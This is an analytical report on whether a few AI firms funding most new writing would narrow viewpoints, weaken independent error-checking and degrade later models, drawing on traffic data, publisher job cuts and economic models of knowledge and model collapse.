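# If a few AI firms paid for most new writing: effects on viewpoints, error correction and later models

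## What the forecast says and what must be true for it to happen

The open web is the part of the internet where anyone can publish a page and anyone can read or copy it without a contract. It includes newspapers' free pages, trade magazines, hobby forums and personal blogs. AI firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train and sell large general-purpose language models, have taken much of their training text from the open web, and their products now answer many of the questions that people used to visit those pages to answer. In 2025 Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, described several possible outcomes. In one, about five AI firms employ the world's journalists and researchers. People would then read work that a few companies had decided to pay for, and later models would learn from it.

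### How search paid for publishing

A search engine uses crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, to build its index. Publishers let the crawlers in for free because the search engine sent readers to their sites. *Cloudflare’s 2025 Annual Founders’ Letter* (Prince and Zatlyn, 2025) describes the trade in three steps: make something people want, get found, and turn the visits into something of value. That value usually came from advertising or subscriptions, and sometimes from selling goods or just the pleasure of knowing that somebody was reading.

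Google sent readers to publishers and, after buying the advertising company DoubleClick, also ran much of the system that sold the advertisements those readers saw. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) retells this history from a podcast interview with Prince. So the open web already had one dominant patron. But Google paid by the visit and did not order the articles, and a publisher nobody at Google had heard of could live on the proceeds. However, visits are a poor measure of worth. Prince and Zatlyn complain of media companies that wrote headlines to provoke as much stress as possible, because stress brought clicks.

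A reader who gets a summary from an AI has no need to open the page behind it, so the publisher shows no advertisement and gains no subscriber. Prince and Zatlyn think software agents that read on a person's behalf make this worse, because one agent could read a newspaper through a single subscription and pass the contents to many users. Shops suffer less than people who write product reviews, because a customer who gets a camera recommendation from a chatbot still has to buy the camera somewhere.

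### How web text reaches a model

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model predicts each next fragment of a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more likely. This is how facts, phrasings and arguments that recur in the text influence the model. Post-training then uses far less material, consisting of chosen examples of good answers, people's ratings of answers, and tasks with a score, to shape how the model answers, including its tone and what it declines to do. A finished product may also search the web while it answers, which changes the answer but not the model.

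*Content Independence Day, one year on*, a July 2026 Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that crawling for AI training made up 52 percent of the crawler requests whose purpose the company could identify, up from 22 percent in spring 2025.

For pretraining, AI firms have mostly gathered text that other people had already written for their own reasons. For post-training, they routinely order material through contractors such as Scale AI, which organises and labels data for model developers. Prince has cited Scale AI's business as a sign that it would not be a big step for AI firms to run their own newsrooms.

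### Prince's three futures

Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince About Internet History* (September 2025) gives the fullest account. Prince first described to Ben Thompson, the newsletter's author, a scenario in which nothing replaces the lost income and journalists, academics and researchers stop producing. He did not expect this to happen because, as he has said elsewhere, AI systems depend on what such people write.

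Prince's next possibility was patronage, as in Florence in the 1400s, where the Medici banking family paid artists and scholars. He asked Thompson to imagine Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting up his own version of the Associated Press news agency or buying the research company Gartner. Prince said that plenty of journalists are out of work and that opening bureaus is not very expensive. He expected a conservative AI firm, a liberal one, a Chinese one and an Indian one. He thought the Europeans would try to build their own, fail, and use the liberal American one. He saw a harm to readers, because if an AI subscription cost thousands of dollars a year, even wealthy people would probably choose only one, and everything they knew would come through it.

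He prefers a future in which AI firms pass part of their revenue to many independent creators. His rough proposal was one dollar a year for each monthly user, which he estimated would raise about $10 billion, enough to replace all the advertising income of the web outside closed platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. But Weiss and colleagues count 2.5 billion people who use generative AI, so a dollar each would raise only $2.5 billion unless the same person is counted several times. Raising $10 billion would take about four dollars per person, which is still a small charge on a paid subscription but a less trivial one for a free service.

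Prince has varied in how likely he considers the patronage future. He told Stratechery that it was "not inconceivable". In the same month he called it "frighteningly likely" on a WIRED podcast, according to Gizmodo's *Cloudflare CEO’s ‘Frighteningly Likely’ Forecast for How AI Will Ruin the Internet*. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Cloudflare CEO warns of a ‘Black Mirror’ outcome*, reported from a conference panel that he rated it more likely than starvation. He gave no probability or date on any of these occasions, so it is best read as a scenario.

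Under patronage, AI firms buy commissioned content, new material that exists because they ordered it, while in the future Prince prefers they buy licensed content, which somebody else chose to produce. In practice the two could overlap. Prince expects most of the money to move through direct deals between large publishers and large AI firms, which would already give a few buyers a good deal of influence. He also expects AI firms to compete as Netflix does, by offering material their rivals lack. In *Blocking AI crawlers to save the internet*, a 2025 interview on the Masters of Scale podcast, he gave the example of a Taylor Swift interview that one AI firm holds exclusively for a week. Netflix pays for new films as well as licensing old ones, and an AI firm that wants exclusive reporting may find it simplest to hire the reporter.

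Prince has a commercial interest in his forecasts, because a frightening account of patronage helps sell the tools Cloudflare offers website owners for blocking AI crawlers and charging them. Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that from 15 September the company would extend the default to pages with advertisements. *Pay Per Use* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes a scheme, now being tested, in which AI firms report which publishers' work they used and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts. *Everything we launched during Birthday Week 2026* (Cloudflare, 2026) lists another product, which lets sellers charge AI agents for access to sites and datasets. Prince's forecasts therefore need support from people with nothing to sell, although Cloudflare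 does have records of crawling that few outsiders have, because more than a fifth of the web sits behind its network.

### The Swiss cheese argument

Prince bases his optimism on a comparison he has used since at least the summer of 2025, when the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly interviewed him. Language models together, he says, hold a fair but imperfect record of what humanity has written down, like a block of Swiss cheese with a lot of cheese and a lot of holes. When a new article appears, an AI firm can in principle calculate whether it fills a hole or adds to what the models already cover well. Prince argues that chips and talented engineers will become ordinary purchases over time, so AI firms will have to compete on what their models know and will pay most for whatever fills holes.

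Prince illustrates how the market might work with Spotify, which he says publishes a list of searches that its catalogue answers badly, and musicians write songs to fit. Prince and Zatlyn imagine an AI firm doing the same for writers, telling them that its subscribers keep asking about the carrying capacity of unladen swallows and that it has too little on the subject. To set prices, Prince told Stratechery, each AI firm should use its own algorithm to rank material by how reputable the source is and how novel the content is. His main evidence that prices already follow novelty is that Reddit, the discussion site, earned about seven times as much from AI firms as *The New York Times* did for a roughly similar quantity of text.

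By April 2026 he had turned this into a forecast. At a conference covered in Semafor's *CEO predicts 'next golden era' for content amid legacy media destruction* (2026), he said that many existing media companies were about to be crushed and that a golden era of content creation would follow, because local and distinctive material would gain value. His example was *The Park Record*, the Utah newspaper he bought in 2023, which was on course to earn more in 2026 from licensing to AI firms than from digital media. He saw value even in reporters' unpublished notes, but much less in national coverage. One newspaper whose owner also runs Cloudflare is thin evidence for a market, but it does show that at least one AI firm will pay for small-town news.

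Better prices would not solve one problem with the argument. An AI firm can see a gap where its users ask questions and its model answers badly. Gaps that nobody has thought to ask about are harder to see, and much reporting consists of finding things that no reader was searching for.

### Five links

Prince's warning is mainly about readers. The larger worry, that a few firms' purchases could weaken what people and models alike have to learn from, needs five things to happen:

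1. Independent publishing on the open web shrinks, because nothing replaces the income that AI answers take away.
2. A few AI firms become the main buyers of new reporting and research.
3. Their choices narrow the material that writers produce.
4. People catch fewer mistakes, because fewer of them have looked into the same question separately.
5. Later models inherit the narrower and less corrected record.

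Each of these conditions could fail. In March 2026, Prince said in Masters of Scale's *The internet is breaking. So what's next?* that people were creating new websites faster than ever. But a count of sites is poor evidence of how many pay anyone to find things out, and Weiss and colleagues, who have good reason to promote licensing, think it unlikely to fully replace what publishers have lost. AI firms may also never become patrons, because each would rather not pay while a rival takes the same pages for free. Prince says OpenAI and Anthropic tell him they will pay for content as soon as Google does. A long stand-off leads toward starvation, with universities, charities, governments and loyal subscribers supporting whatever survives.

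Later, competition for exclusive material might widen the range of what writers produce, as in the Swiss cheese argument. AI systems might also take over some of the checking that rival newsrooms do now. Developers keep their archives, so a model trained in 2030 can still learn from the web of 2015. Any narrowing would therefore show first in what models know about recent events.

The forecast requires all five conditions to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. If, for illustration, each had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five together would have a chance of about 17 percent. That figure understates the risk in one respect, because some of the harm could happen without all five. For example, if local papers close and no AI firm hires their reporters, fewer people will be there to catch mistakes, and models will still learn from the thinner record.

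### Three meanings of diversity

Whether a few buyers would "narrow" the material depends on what one counts. Topical variety is the number of subjects writers cover. Viewpoint diversity is the number of positions they argue on the same subject. Independent sources are those that investigated the same question separately, so that a mistake by one does not cause a mistake by another.

Suppose five reporters at five small outlets in a town all investigate its water supply. Each takes samples and interviews engineers. Three conclude that the town should replace its pipes, one concludes that it should treat the water differently, and one concludes that the water is fine. An AI firm then hires all five. Its managers see five reports on water and none on the schools, the roads, the hospital or the police, so they leave one reporter on water and move the other four to those subjects.

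| | Five outlets, all on water | One employer, five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | 1 | 5 |
| Positions argued about the water | 3 | 1 |
| Independent sources on the water | 5 | 1 |

The payroll has not changed, and the reporters now cover five times as many topics. By the Swiss cheese standard the managers did well, because the second to fifth water stories mostly repeated what the first had covered. But suppose the remaining water reporter took samples only at the treatment works, where the water is clean, and lead enters it later from old pipes under the houses. Before the reorganisation, a rival who sampled a kitchen tap could have exposed the error, but now no one else is checking the water. A later model may be trained on forty pages that copied the mistaken story, with no label in the raw pretraining text to show that all forty came from one reporter.

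Prince's remark about the big newspapers has the same problem. He told Stratechery that *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Boston Globe* differ little for a language model, because "the facts are the facts". This is reasonable as a statement about novelty. But when two newspapers send their own reporters and both find the same facts, the second has confirmed the first, and an AI firm that set prices by novelty would pay nothing for that confirmation. A firm could reward confirmation through Prince's other scale, reputation, but he has not explained how.

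Counting outlets or opinions is not enough either. Five papers that reprint the water company's press release amount to one source. If five columnists disagree about what to do but all rely on the same faulty test, none of them is checking the test, even though their viewpoints are diverse.

In the patronage future, a conservative AI firm and a liberal one might each send a reporter to the town, producing two independent accounts and probably two opinions. But only one account and one opinion would reach a resident who subscribed to just one of the firms, or a model whose developer had no access to the other firm's reporting.

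## Is independent publishing on the open web shrinking?

The forecast depends first on independent writers and newsrooms publishing less than they did, but most of the evidence is about visits, not output. News sites have lost roughly a third of their American visits since 2024, but a newspaper can lose a million people who each came once from a search and still keep every reporter. It can also keep its readers and lay off staff because advertisers pay less for each reader. Lost visits therefore matter only to the extent that they reduce publishers' income, and lost income matters only to the extent that it reduces what people investigate and publish.

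### Visits to news sites and to the rest of the web

In September 2026, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charted estimates from Similarweb, which models web traffic from a panel of people whose browsing it can observe. American traffic to top news sites fell 30 percent, from a peak of about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the number of sites as about 100. The visit figures cannot be monthly totals for all the sites together, because other Similarweb data put the monthly total for just 50 sites in the billions. The percentage is more useful, but it is measured from the month of a presidential election, when Americans read more news than usual.

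A longer series helps with the election problem. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) puts July visits to the 50 biggest news sites in the United States at 4 billion in 2023, 4.9 billion in 2024 and 3.1 billion in 2026. The fall is 37 percent from 2024 but about 22 percent from 2023. July 2024 was an extraordinary month for news, in which a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally and Joe Biden left the presidential race. But the series follows the sites that were biggest in 2026 and omits any that lost enough traffic to drop off the list, so the leading sites of 2023 probably did worse than these figures suggest.

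Individual sites differed widely. *USA Today* fell from 203.5 million American visits in November 2024 to 89.9 million in July 2026, while *The New York Times* had almost exactly as many as three years before. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that the top 20 news sites in Britain lost 26 percent of their traffic in a year and that none of them grew. *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reported that only 10 of the 50 biggest English-language news sites were growing in October 2026.

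The web as a whole has done better than news. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis of the million most-visited sites by SparkToro, an audience research company. Visits fell 12.2 percent between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. The top 100 sites raised their share from 33.3 to 36.2 percent, a smaller gain than Rand Fishkin, who ran the analysis, had expected. SparkToro also calculated that visits per internet user fell 29 percent. That figure is less reliable, because the estimated number of users jumped in 2025, largely because India and China revised their official statistics. The data also exclude apps, so they no longer count a person who moves from reading websites to watching TikTok on a phone. Visits to the top 1,000 sites have stayed at around 300 billion a month for five years, according to Axios' *Web rot rising*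 (2026).

### How much of the loss comes from AI summaries

Google began showing AI Overviews, machine-written summaries above the ordinary links, to all American users in May 2024. DMG Media's *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, a 2025 submission to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, contains some of the most alarming figures on how they affect clicks. When the company's pages ranked in the top ten results on desktop and Google showed no summary, British users clicked through 25.23 percent of the time. When Google showed a summary and a visible *Daily Mail* link, they clicked 2.79 percent of the time, a fall of 89 percent.

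The 89 percent loss applies only to searches that showed a summary. By DMG Media's own tracking, summaries appeared for nearly 14 percent of its British search terms. If those terms brought in average traffic, the company would have lost about 12 percent of its search visits, which is serious but much smaller than 89 percent. The comparison may also overstate the summaries' effect, because Google chooses which searches get one. If it favours questions with short answers, people might have clicked less on those searches anyway. DMG Media was also asking the regulator to make Google pay for its articles.

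*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of a panel of Google users, reports that users clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. This study also has difficulty establishing whether the summaries caused the difference, as its text acknowledges.

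An experiment can separate the effect of AI summaries from the effect of the kinds of searches that trigger them. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to use a desktop browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to see Google unchanged, to see it with the summaries hidden and the ordinary links moved up, or to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary links when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown, which is 38 percent fewer. On searches that triggered no summary, these two groups clicked about equally often, as we would expect if the summaries caused the gap.

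People who saw summaries did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction in clicks at 39.8 percent. They also reported that people who clicked through did not stay longer on the publisher's site, although Google had said that its summaries send higher-quality visitors.

Summaries appeared on about 42 percent of the searches in the experiment. If those searches would otherwise have produced about as many clicks each as the rest, the summaries removed roughly 16 percent of all clicks from Google to other sites. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has called overall click volume "relatively stable" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The experiment makes it hard to believe that summaries leave clicks unchanged, although people may have searched more for other reasons, and this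 could have hidden the loss.

Sixteen percent is still much less than the 42 percent fall in search visits to the 50 biggest American news sites between July 2024 and July 2026. Tobitt found that search supplied about 32 percent of those sites' traffic on average in 2024, so it would account for only a little over a third of the 1.8 billion monthly visits they lost. The other visits had come from people who, for example, typed the address or followed a link on social media. A summary on a Google results page cannot have intercepted those people, though some of them may now ask a chatbot for the news.

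Publishers' troubles with readers and platforms began before AI search. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that for some time fewer people have been going directly to news sites or searching for them by name, and that AI is not the root cause. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) reports that Facebook began abandoning its news products in 2022 and blocked news in Canada in 2023, and that Twitter, under Elon Musk, slowed the loading of links to some news sites. Publishers have also deliberately turned readers away. PPC Land reported that the BBC fell from seventh to twelfth among news sites in the United States in July 2025, after it started charging American readers $8.99 a month. A year later, its American traffic was slightly above its July 2023 level.

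AI services send very little traffic in return. They supplied 0.4 percent of visits to the 50 biggest American news sites in July 2026. Nielsen's *How might the incentives for (news) content to ground AI output* reports that 2,576 sites received about 6 billion referrals from Google and 4.6 million from ChatGPT in late 2025.

### From lost visits to lost reporting

Visits vary greatly in value. DMG Media told the regulator that a reader who opens the *Daily Mail* home page and reads for half an hour is worth much more than one who follows a single link from a search. A publisher that loses a third of its visits, mostly single visits from search, will therefore lose less than a third of its income. Its income may fall further later, because some of those search visitors used to become subscribers.

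Small publishers have lost more search traffic than large ones and have less to replace it with. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) uses data from Chartbeat, which measures readership for thousands of client websites. Over two years, publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60 percent of their visits from search engines, while those with more than 100,000 lost 22 percent. Yet average page views across all the publishers fell only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which is normal after an election year. Bigger publishers partly made up for lost search traffic with direct visits and by getting visitors to open more pages. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that the 280 media executives the Reuters Institute surveyed expect search referrals to fall a further 43 percent within three years.

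A publisher's finances can improve while its search traffic falls. Tobitt reported in September 2026 that *The Washington Post* was on course to break even after four years of losses (*Washington Post 'on track to break even' after four years of losses*). A newspaper can break even by earning more or by spending less on journalism, so better finances are not evidence of more reporting.

Job cuts come closer to measuring output. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* links Business Insider's decision to cut 21 percent of its staff to a 55 percent drop in search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, though Google launched its summaries for all Americans only two years into that period. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* (Tobitt,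 2026) reports that the British publisher Reach proposed in September 2026 to cut 160 editorial jobs and close three local news sites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo. *The Telegraph* announced up to 100 cuts the following month. *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the newspaper's reason was its ambition to become a "global, AI-powered" business, so it may be hoping to publish as much with fewer people.

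These announcements do not show that job losses are accelerating. Press Gazette's annual tally, apparently for 2025, found about 3,400 reported redundancies, 11 percent fewer than the year before, according to a summary in its *Top 50 US news websites*. Some newsrooms are also hiring. *The Guardian* planned about 55 new jobs, according to *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push* (Tobitt, 2026). A tally of redundancies leaves out both new hiring and freelancers who get less work, so it is a poor guide to the total number of working reporters.

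What newspapers cut matters as much as how many people they lay off, and the spread of Craigslist offers some evidence of what they cut when they lose advertising. Craigslist, a website for mostly free classified advertisements, reached American counties at different times between 1995 and 2009. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2024) used those differences in timing to compare newspapers that had relied heavily on classified advertising with those that had relied on it less. After Craigslist arrived, the heavily reliant papers cut more newsroom staff, disproportionately editors who covered politics. They then printed less about politics. Their readership fell, and people did not make up the difference by following the news elsewhere.

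Advertisements for used cars and flats had been paying for political coverage that did not cover its own costs. Search income works somewhat differently, because a publisher earns it page by page. The first articles to become unprofitable will probably be those written to attract search traffic, such as explainers, recipes and product reviews, and readers might not miss all of them. But where income from these articles helps pay for a reporter who attends council meetings, the Craigslist result suggests that the reporter's job is at risk too.

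Newsletters are growing while many newspapers shrink. American visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by individual writers and small publications, rose 179 percent in three years to 95.9 million in July 2026. Substack had passed five million paid subscriptions by March 2025. Some of these newsletters replace lost journalism, and they come from many separate writers, which is what would disappear under the forecast. But a lone writer cannot easily replace a newsroom that has photographers, lawyers and a reporter at the courthouse. Newsletters that only subscribers can read are also no longer part of the open web, though they are still independent publishing.

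### Volunteers

Unpaid contributors write much of the most useful text on the open web. Chatbots soon reduced activity on one site that depends on them, Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen about 25 percent relative to those sites. Experienced and inexperienced users alike posted less, and the quality of the remaining posts did not noticeably change, so the site was losing more than beginners' repeated questions.

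Wikipedia has lost some readers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about 500,000 English articles with the same articles in German. About 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, where Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Google did not turn them on by default in Germany that year. Average monthly search visits per English article fell about 16 percent after the launch, from 4,222 to 3,559, while visits to the German articles fell about 11 percent without the summaries. The English articles therefore received about 5 percent fewer visits than they would have if they had followed the German trend, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month. A comparison with French gave nearly the same result. The loss among people who saw a summary must have been larger, because many of the English edition's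 readers were not yet being shown any.

Evidence of a decline in editing is weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two studies. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles after ChatGPT launched, but found less clear signs of a drop in editing. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to Google's AI Overviews, perhaps because these summaries link to Reddit so often. Volunteers have therefore not abandoned the web in general. Stack Overflow declined because a chatbot could answer the questions its users used to post.

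### Text that AI firms may not collect

A newsroom can thrive even if its articles are no longer included in the text used to train models. According to BuzzStream figures that Nielsen cites, 79 percent of top news sites block crawlers that gather training text, and 71 percent block crawlers that fetch pages to help a chatbot answer a question. Most sites do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers they do not want. The file works only if the crawler's operator respects it, so some publishers also use enforcement tools such as Cloudflare's. Publishers can make exceptions for AI firms that pay them.

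Publishers have found it harder to keep their work from Google than from other AI firms. DMG Media complained in 2025 that it could not keep its articles out of Google's AI products without giving up its place in search results. Google has since let sites opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Abu-Fadel.

Blocking crawlers changes the mix of text as well as the amount. Public relations workers outnumber reporters in the United States by 6.4 to 1, Nielsen writes, and their clients pay them to get messages into AI answers, so they have good reason not to block crawlers. Many good sources also allow crawling. NASA, the World Bank and many leading universities are among the 500 biggest domains in a recent crawl by Common Crawl, which collects web pages for anyone to use. But press offices and public agencies mainly publish what their own institutions want or have a duty to say. If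 the newspapers that check them disappear from the freely available text, a developer could gather more pages than ever and still have fewer independent accounts of what those institutions did.

### How far "collapse" fits

Small publishers' search traffic has collapsed. The web as a whole has not, with visits down by about an eighth in more than four years, and the evidence on jobs does not show a collapse in journalism either. The biggest news sites have declined steeply, but AI summaries probably caused less than half of that decline.

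The first link in the forecast therefore holds in part, most clearly for small publishers that depended on search. If Kent Live closes, for example, national figures for visits and jobs will hardly change, but people in Kent will have one fewer newsroom that might catch another's mistakes.

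## Why free AI answers can reduce what people add to public knowledge

Newsrooms shrink when their income falls, but most of the programmers who stopped answering questions on Stack Overflow were unpaid. Many people like them add to public knowledge while solving their own problems. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe how AI could lead such people to contribute less, even if each of them makes a sensible choice. Neither team fitted its model to data, so the models are useful mainly for showing what would have to be true for this to happen.

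### Knowledge as a by-product

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone in a field, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. They assume that good decisions need both, and that the details of a case are useless to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret them.

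An engineer who tracks down a rare software bug learns how to repair her own system, and also learns something about the software that other engineers could use. She did the work to repair her system, and the people who benefit from the general lesson are unlikely to pay her for it. In the model, each person's effort produces a private signal about their own case and a weak public signal, which the community pools with everyone else's. One person's contribution barely changes the pool, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work.

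AI advice replaces what people would otherwise learn by investigating problems themselves. If a chatbot can tell an engineer how to fix her system, she has less reason to investigate, and she is right to save the time. But public knowledge then loses what she would have contributed. It needs regular additions because old knowledge becomes less accurate as the world changes.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the shared stock of general knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. In each period people's contributions add precision, and then change in the world adds variance:

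next stock = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (stock + contributions) + change]

Suppose the stock of general knowledge is 5, people contribute 5, and change adds 0.1 to the variance. The contributions raise the stock to 10, which is a variance of 1/10, or 0.1. Change then raises the variance to 0.2, so the next generation starts with a stock of 5 again. If AI advice cuts contributions to 2, the next stock is only about 4.1, and it would eventually settle near 3.6 if contributions stayed at 2. But general knowledge makes it worthwhile to investigate one's own case, so as the stock falls, people have less reason to make an effort and contributions fall further.

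### Where the decline stops

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by one percent. The critical value is four, at which people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward fell by 10 percent.

The number four comes from the case where little general knowledge is left. If the stock halves, a quarter of the previous contributions is enough to keep it at its new level. The reward for effort falls by about 29 percent, because it varies with the square root of the stock. With an elasticity of exactly four, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is just enough. With a higher elasticity, they cut it further, and the remaining knowledge gradually disappears.

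If the elasticity is below four, the stock of knowledge always returns to a single high level. More accurate AI advice lowers that level but cannot start a collapse. If the elasticity is above four, the stock can settle at either a high level or zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. A community that starts above the tipping point between these levels keeps most of its knowledge, and one that starts below it gradually loses everything.

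More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the high level disappears and every community ends at zero. A small improvement in AI can therefore greatly change where a community ends up, although it may take generations to get there.

In the model, modestly accurate AI can make people better off in the long run even as general knowledge shrinks, because they gain from its advice. Very accurate AI makes them worse off. At the extreme, everyone receives excellent advice about their own case but nobody knows enough to use it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that such advice is worthless without general knowledge, yet a patient can benefit from the right pill without understanding the disease. The AI in the basic model also has no general knowledge to pass on, whereas real chatbots explain diseases as well as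 recommend treatments. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that the internet and other tools had already pooled general knowledge fairly well.

### Pooling, machine discoveries and a limit on accuracy

Better pooling of human knowledge always helps in this model. It gives everyone more general knowledge, which makes their own investigations more useful and so encourages effort. It also lowers the tipping point. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) lists public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples of pooling. But in very large communities, each doubling in size raises the accuracy of AI advice that the community can withstand by only the same amount.

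"Always" also relies on the generous assumptions that each person's signal has its own separate error and that pooling loses nothing. The first assumption fails on a forum where a hundred people repeat one person's mistake. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a separate model to show that replacing specialised local aggregators with a single global one worsens learning about at least one thing.

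Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also consider synthetic data, which an AI generates for itself, and treat it as an extra flow of general knowledge that needs no human effort. The stock of general knowledge then can't settle at zero, because synthetic data keeps adding to it. More accurate advice still discourages human effort and lowers the stock, but more synthetic data raises it. Synthetic data has to contain real knowledge to have this effect, so it works best where a machine can check the result, as with a mathematical proof. An AI cannot find out what happened at a council meeting by generating more text about it.

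They propose making AI advice less accurate on purpose. A regulator would first suppress personalised advice completely, so that people rebuild the shared stock of knowledge, and then allow it with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The first phase works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that would apply without AI. The limit would also be hard to set. In the collapse-prone case, the best accuracy for a very large community is more than 80 percent of the accuracy that destroys its knowledge, so a regulator who set the limit slightly too high could allow the collapse.

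Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the proposal politically unrealistic because no developer wants to make its own product worse and a country that acted alone would fall behind. They think limits in particular professions are more feasible, since several professions already restrict how people may give advice. They prefer strengthening the pooling of checked human knowledge, which the model supports and which doesn't require anyone to give up accurate advice.

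### The collaboration game

In the first model, AI advice stays accurate while human knowledge declines. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) instead studies an AI that gets worse as more people use it. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and rare content that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. People who publish AI-written work can therefore make later models worse if developers train on it.

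In their collaboration game, two people produce something together, such as a report, and share the benefits. Each can do their part by hand, get an AI to do it, or do nothing. Work by hand has a value of b, half of which goes to the partner, and costs the worker c_h. Work by AI costs less, c_a, and has a value of

a = b − m·x

where x is the share of people using AI and m is the strength of model collapse. People gradually copy whichever choice pays best.

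Without AI, everyone works if b is greater than 2c_h, because a worker gets only half the value (b) but bears the whole cost (c_h). Baumann and colleagues call such tasks high-incentive. If b is less than 2c_h, nobody works, even when the pair together would gain.

Once AI is available, everyone uses it as long as m stays below a critical value, min(b, 2c_h) − 2c_a, which is the smaller of two thresholds. Suppose everyone uses AI and the resulting work is worth b − m. Someone who goes back to working by hand gains m/2 in quality but gives up an extra c_h − c_a, so switching is worthwhile only if m exceeds 2c_h − 2c_a. Someone who stops working saves c_a but loses half of b − m, so stopping is worthwhile only if m exceeds b − 2c_a.

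Baumann and colleagues illustrate the game with c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5. With b = 4.5 the task is high-incentive, and the critical value is 4 − 3 = 1. Their low-incentive example has b = 3.5 and a critical value of 0.5. Their formulas give these results:

| Task | m | What people end up doing | Average payoff without AI | Average payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-incentive (b = 4.5) | 0.4 | Everyone uses AI | 2.5 | 2.6 |
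| High-incentive (b = 4.5) | 2 | Half work by hand, half use AI | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Low-incentive (b = 3.5) | 0.4 | Everyone uses AI | 0 | 1.6 |
| Low-incentive (b = 3.5) | 2 | A quarter use AI, the rest do nothing | 0 | 0.375 |

Their main theorem is that if a high-incentive task ends up with some people working by hand and others using AI, everyone is worse off than if AI had never arrived. The second row is an example. With half the people using AI, its work is worth 3.5 instead of 4.5. Each user saves 0.5 in effort and produces work worth 1 less, but half of that loss falls on the partner, so the user breaks even and has no reason to stop. The pair loses 0.5, and since half the population uses AI, the average loss is 0.25.

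The theorem holds for any curve on which AI gets worse with use, but Baumann and colleagues assume this decline. They have not estimated m for journalism or any other task. They class journalism and scientific research as high-incentive work with strong collapse because the output is public and developers train on it. A developer that kept good archives and filtered out poor AI text might face a much smaller m. Low-incentive tasks benefit from AI in all their cases, but people who get used to it there may also use it for work where it does harm.

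### Would people start investigating again?

The models differ in what happens once a decline begins. In the collaboration game, people return to working by hand when AI gets bad enough, so the decline limits itself. In the first model, a decline in general knowledge makes human investigation less rewarding, which can cause further decline. But that model's AI stays equally accurate throughout. If its advice worsened as general knowledge shrank, people would have more reason to investigate for themselves, which might slow the decline.

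*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes a situation in which people can find out a fact themselves at a cost or ask an AI for almost nothing, and the next AI learns from what they write. If the AI is very reliable, more people ask it, so less of the new text comes from people who checked the facts, and the next AI is less reliable. If the AI becomes unreliable, people go back to finding things out themselves. When finding out costs 30 percent of the value of a right answer, the AI settles at 70 percent accuracy, which leaves people no better off than before they had it.

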